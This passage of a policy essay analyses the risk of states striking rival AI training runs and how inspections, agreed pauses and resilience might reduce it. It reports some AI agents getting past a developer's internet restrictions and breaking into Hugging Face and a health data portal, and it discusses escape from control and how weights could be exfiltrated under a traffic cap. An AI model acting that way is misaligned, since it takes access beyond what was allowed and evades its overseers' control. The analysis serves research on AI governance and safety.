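Delaney is one of the few analysts to have estimated probabilities for this. He gives a 70 percent chance of China fearing disempowerment because he expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI improves, though he thinks the Chinese establishment may still find talk of decisive advantages hard to take seriously. He gives a 60 percent chance of Chinese sabotage causing a six-month delay. The strategic logic seems strong to him, but he thinks starting such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult. He also gives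 a 60 percent chance of an American retreat, because he thinks a determined China could do real damage without using nuclear weapons and Americans would strongly prefer to avoid a major war.

These figures imply four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect disempowerment | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
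| China causes the delay and the United States doesn't back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

Delaney presents the last figure as the chance that MAIM actually happens. The 17 percent deserves as much attention, because it covers the case in which China has seriously damaged American AI and the United States has refused to give way. Most routes to nuclear war would start from that case, though the figure is not an estimate of how likely such a war is.

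Neither figure is the chance of a missile strike. The second estimate also covers cyberattacks, covert sabotage and the assassination of researchers, and Delaney says the most severe of these are much less likely than the mildest. Purely as an illustration, if one in ten of the successful campaigns involved missiles, the chance of a missile strike would be about 4 percent.

The estimates are one analyst's judgment. Lowering each by 10 percentage points reduces the joint probability from 25 percent to 15 percent, and raising each by 10 points increases it to 39 percent. Delaney treats the three claims as largely independent, but notes that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. The estimates don't show whether China would be more likely to act in the last month of a run than in the first.

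### Talk of strikes in Washington and Beijing

Stokes's study for CNAS, published in August 2026, considers what the United States could do if China were about to reach AGI first. It recommends a scenario exercise and reviews the options. Stokes writes that a country that has fallen behind could "try to sabotage the leading state's AGI systems" by infiltration or cyberattack (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He thinks cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. He describes missiles and bombs as the final option, which would "be the most dangerous and carry the most escalation risk", according to TechRadar.

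He was urging officials to study the option of bombing China, though some headlines said he was calling for it. Governments study many attacks that they never carry out, as the United States did in 1964. Still, a former White House official at a well-connected think tank had put the idea in print, along with its dangers. A year earlier, Wildeford and Delaney had described such strikes as beyond the pale. They probably still are for most governments, but people in Washington can now discuss them in public.

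*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, called the talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". It noted that China and the United States are both nuclear powers and that CNAS has long advised the American government, and it warned that the ideas could become official policy. The editorial doesn't show what Chinese military planners think, but if they read the study similarly, they have a new reason to protect or hide data centers.

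Exercises offer some evidence of how officials might behave. In RAND's exercise on a Chinese push for AGI, players' advice depended on how much time they thought the United States had, and they disagreed about this even though they all had the same scenario. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a large advantage wanted more aggressive action. Players don't have to live with a war afterwards, so they may be bolder than a real cabinet.

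## What could take the pressure off?

In the strike-or-wait model, h is the chance that the window closes while a government waits, and the government should strike at once if h is above a certain threshold. A measure relieves the pressure if it lowers h or raises that threshold.

The table's baseline is a training run with a 50% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous run would cause a loss of 100, of which an early strike would prevent 60 and a late strike none. Striking at either time adds a loss of 20.

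| Change to the starting case | Strike at once if h is above |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| New evidence lowers the chance of danger to 40% | 75% |
| A late strike would avert 30 | 67% |
| Striking costs 25 | 71% |
| An early strike averts only 50 | 67% |
| An early strike averts 80 | 33% |
| The possible loss is 50, and an early strike averts 30 | Never |

The consequences an attacker would face are probably the easiest of these to change, because a threat of retaliation doesn't require inspectors. But if the threat fails to prevent a strike, the war will be worse.

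### Advance notice and agreed pauses

Governments could agree to tell each other when a large run will start and end. If a government could otherwise date the run only to within 60 days, an honest notice would give it up to 60 more days to learn about the run. But a state planning a dash could announce a false date and copy the weights a month before that date. Even an honest developer might prefer to keep quiet, because a hostile rival would learn from the notice how long it has left to attack.

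Notice would work better alongside agreed pauses, when the developer stops training and shares its test results before continuing. The window can't close while a run has really stopped, so even a short pause can matter. In the earlier timetable, the government that was nine days late would have had a day to spare if the run had paused for ten days in the last month. The government with no plans would have needed a 26-day pause.

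A $38 billion site that lasts five years loses about $21 million of its value a day, so 30 days of pauses would cost more than $600 million, less whatever the owner earned from other work on the chips. The developer would also lose time to competitors unless they paused for as long. If both sides' runs include 30 days of pauses, a leader that was 50 days ahead stays 50 days ahead, which should make the bargain easier to accept.

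Developers can pause training and resume it later. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run got past the company's internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause other training of its most capable models until it was confident in new safeguards. OpenAI made these decisions for its own safety reasons and did not ask any foreign rival to do the same. A foreign government would probably want a pause longer than two weeks, because OpenAI needed 25 days to get from a suspicion about Astra to a firm conclusion.

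But a rival might not have been able to check any of this. Foreign governments had to rely on OpenAI's statements and their own spies. If a developer stops training and uses the same chips to serve customers, the site still draws power and gives off heat, so it may look the same in satellite images.

### What inspectors would have to verify

A pause gives a rival little reason to wait if the developer has a recent checkpoint at another site, because a late strike would then achieve little. Negotiators would therefore probably want limits on where the developer keeps its checkpoints and weights. Inspectors would then have to establish that:

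- the country has declared every site that could finish the run;
- the run has used about as much compute as its owner claims;
- a paused run has really stopped;
- nobody has taken a checkpoint or the weights out of the declared site;
- nobody is continuing the run from a copy somewhere else.

Chips are fairly easy to check, because inspectors can take a sample. Suppose a developer has secretly removed 1 percent of the chips from a site that should have 471,000. An inspector who looks for 300 of the 471,000, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. The 4,710 missing chips would also need a building, power and cooling elsewhere.

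Sampling doesn't work for files, because copying a checkpoint leaves the original in place. An inspector who finds every declared checkpoint still doesn't know whether any were copied. The inspector would have to show that no copy had left by any route since the first day of the run, and a team that arrives later can't tell what left before it got there.

Inspectors could slow any attempt to send a model out of the site by capping its outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, the 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model would take 111 days to send, and the 2 terabytes of finished weights about 18 and a half days. But an engineer could compress the weights to half a byte each, with some loss of quality, and send them in under five days. The cap would also make it impractical to train one model across several sites, because they would have to exchange far more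 data than it allows.

It would be more practical to track the chips that a hidden copy would need. If the developer had a secret site with 5 percent of the main site's compute, and smuggled out a checkpoint with 30 days of training left, the secret site would need 600 days to finish the run. With two days left, it would need 40 days, and finished weights would need no more training. So the best time for a pause is well before the end, while a hidden copy is still of little use. However, tests of a half-trained model are a poorer guide to what the finished one will do.

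Limits on copies can also backfire. If they raise what an early strike averts from 60 to 80, the threshold for striking falls from 50 to 33 percent. Before the agreement, a government with an h of 40 percent was better off waiting. If the limits reduced h only to 35 percent, it would now do better to strike. A sealed backup in a third country, which neither side could open alone, would at least protect the developer's work from a fire.

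Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it believes the other will, so reliable verification could be enough to prevent the race. They also argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, which are the conditions under which verification has worked in the past. That description fits a secret government laboratory better than the frontier training runs of 2026, which companies carry out on the same kinds of chips they use to serve customers, and sometimes in the same buildings.

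### Interrupting a run without destroying it

A government that couldn't negotiate a pause might try to impose one, for example with a cyberattack that suspends training but leaves the machines intact. Suppose h is 60 percent in the starting case, so that the expected loss is 40 from striking at once and 42 from waiting. If an interruption caused a loss of 2 and cut h to 20 percent, the expected loss would fall to 36, less than either.

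But in the first few hours, the victim may not be able to tell an interruption from the start of a larger attack, because a missile attack might also begin by disrupting computers. If there is a 10 percent chance that the victim will retaliate as if against a full attack, and the interrupting state would lose 50 as a result, the expected loss rises to 41. Interruption is then worse than the strike it was supposed to replace, and it is better only if the chance of such retaliation is below 8 percent.

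The attacker could announce that the interruption was temporary, but it might say the same thing if it was about to bomb the site. Letting the run resume on the promised day would be more convincing, and might make a second announcement easier to believe. Meanwhile, the victim would probably be copying its checkpoints to as many places as it could, ending the period in which a strike could still work, which the attacker had wanted to extend. The victim would also repair the weakness the attacker had used, so the method might work only once.

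Hendrycks and Khoja's idea of using limited sabotage as a warning has the same problem. The problem is probably less serious early in a run, when neither side expects missiles.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Two RAND proposals from 2026 would reduce the reasons for a strike instead of regulating the training run. Under Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, including its ability to trace attacks to their source, and keep investing so that it never fell decisively behind. The most important part is resilience, which means hiding, dispersing, defending and duplicating AI sites, and preparing the whole society to keep working through attacks on its infrastructure. Mazarr wants the country to have so many ways to retaliate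 that an attacker couldn't expect to get away with an attack, even with the help of superintelligence.

Keeping pace with a rival in AI and protecting society both reduce what a country stands to lose from the rival's model. In the table, halving that loss removes the case for an immediate strike. A promise not to attack probably does least by itself. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, and a government that meant to strike would make the same promise. A promise might still help at the start of a crisis. In the earlier example of reciprocal fear, reducing the initial danger from 20 to 10 percent stopped the fear from spreading.

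The parts of this strategy conflict somewhat, because if both countries followed it, each would hide its own AI sites while trying to learn as much as possible about the other's.

Frelinger and Mueller also emphasise resilience in their "AGI Rideout" strategy, which draws on the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. The strategy is meant mainly to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave future leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

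The United States could do all this without China's agreement, which makes it easier to start than inspections or mutual pledges. It would work best if new AI weapons appeared slowly enough for the other side to develop countermeasures. There might be no time for that if superintelligence brought the sudden military leap that Katzke and Futerman consider. China might also see some of the countermeasures as preparations for attack.

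Resilient AI sites make an early strike less tempting. When a strike costs 20 and the run has an even chance of being dangerous, striking isn't worthwhile, whatever h is, if protection has reduced the loss it would avert from 60 to 30. But a developer that no longer fears losing its project has less reason to hold back from a dash.

Which effect matters more depends on how harmful a strike and a dash would be. Suppose, using invented figures, that protecting sites on both sides would cut the chance of a strike from 10 to 2 percent and raise the chance of a dash from 10 to 30 percent. Protection would lower one risk by 8 points and raise the other by 20, so it would be worthwhile only if a strike would do more than two and a half times as much harm as a dash. Someone who expects AI to advance gradually may think a dash would mostly waste money and so readily accept this trade-off, while someone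 who expects a rushed superintelligence to escape control may think a dash is more dangerous than a strike.

A defender of MAIM could add that protection takes years to build, and that whichever side finished building it first could attack with less fear of losing its own project. But exposure to attack restrains a developer least in the last weeks of a run, so removing it may weaken restraint less than it seems to.

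A country can protect its hospitals, power grids and military networks to limit the damage that a rival's AI could do, without making its own training run harder to stop. But a country that could withstand retaliation might also be more willing to strike.

### What the US–China channel covers

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but the wording they published in September 2026 doesn't mention training runs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed such a system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the proposal left out export controls on chips. After a summit between Trump and Xi later that week, each government announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.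 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI", for super intelligence, where China writes "AI".

Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. They set the next round of talks for 27 November and prepared for it through their trade negotiations, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). A trade dispute could therefore disrupt work on the channel. By 1 December the two countries were arguing over an American warning about doing business in China, as WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reports. The United States had also recently made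 it harder for Chinese companies to train models on advanced chips rented in other countries.

Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly expect the channel to carry warnings about things that have already gone wrong. Paul Triolo, a technology-policy consultant, suggests that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country could trigger a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, which could cover some problems in a training run. But a run that went to plan would not trigger a warning, even though a rival that feared domination would worry most about that kind of run.

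The channel could still prevent some false alarms. OpenAI's agents have already broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Australia says one breached a government health data portal. If an American agent got into a Chinese developer's systems in the last week of a run, China might take it for sabotage. Explaining quickly could prevent retaliation, if the American government knew what had happened and China believed the explanation. As Triolo points out, both governments would first need rules requiring big AI companies to report serious incidents to them.

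The US-China talks may come to cover stages of development closer to training. Bessent expects the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion piece for the Chinese news site Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) argues that incident warnings help only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. But release can come months after training ends, which is too late to alert the other country that its chance to strike before the run finishes is ending.

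Bessent says that when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. This might prevent an AI system from ordering a strike by itself, but it wouldn't give humans more time to decide. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement released after the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

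Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can currently support. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Advance notice of training runs would be a smaller concession for him than regulation, because it wouldn't limit what American companies could build. He and Xi will probably meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.
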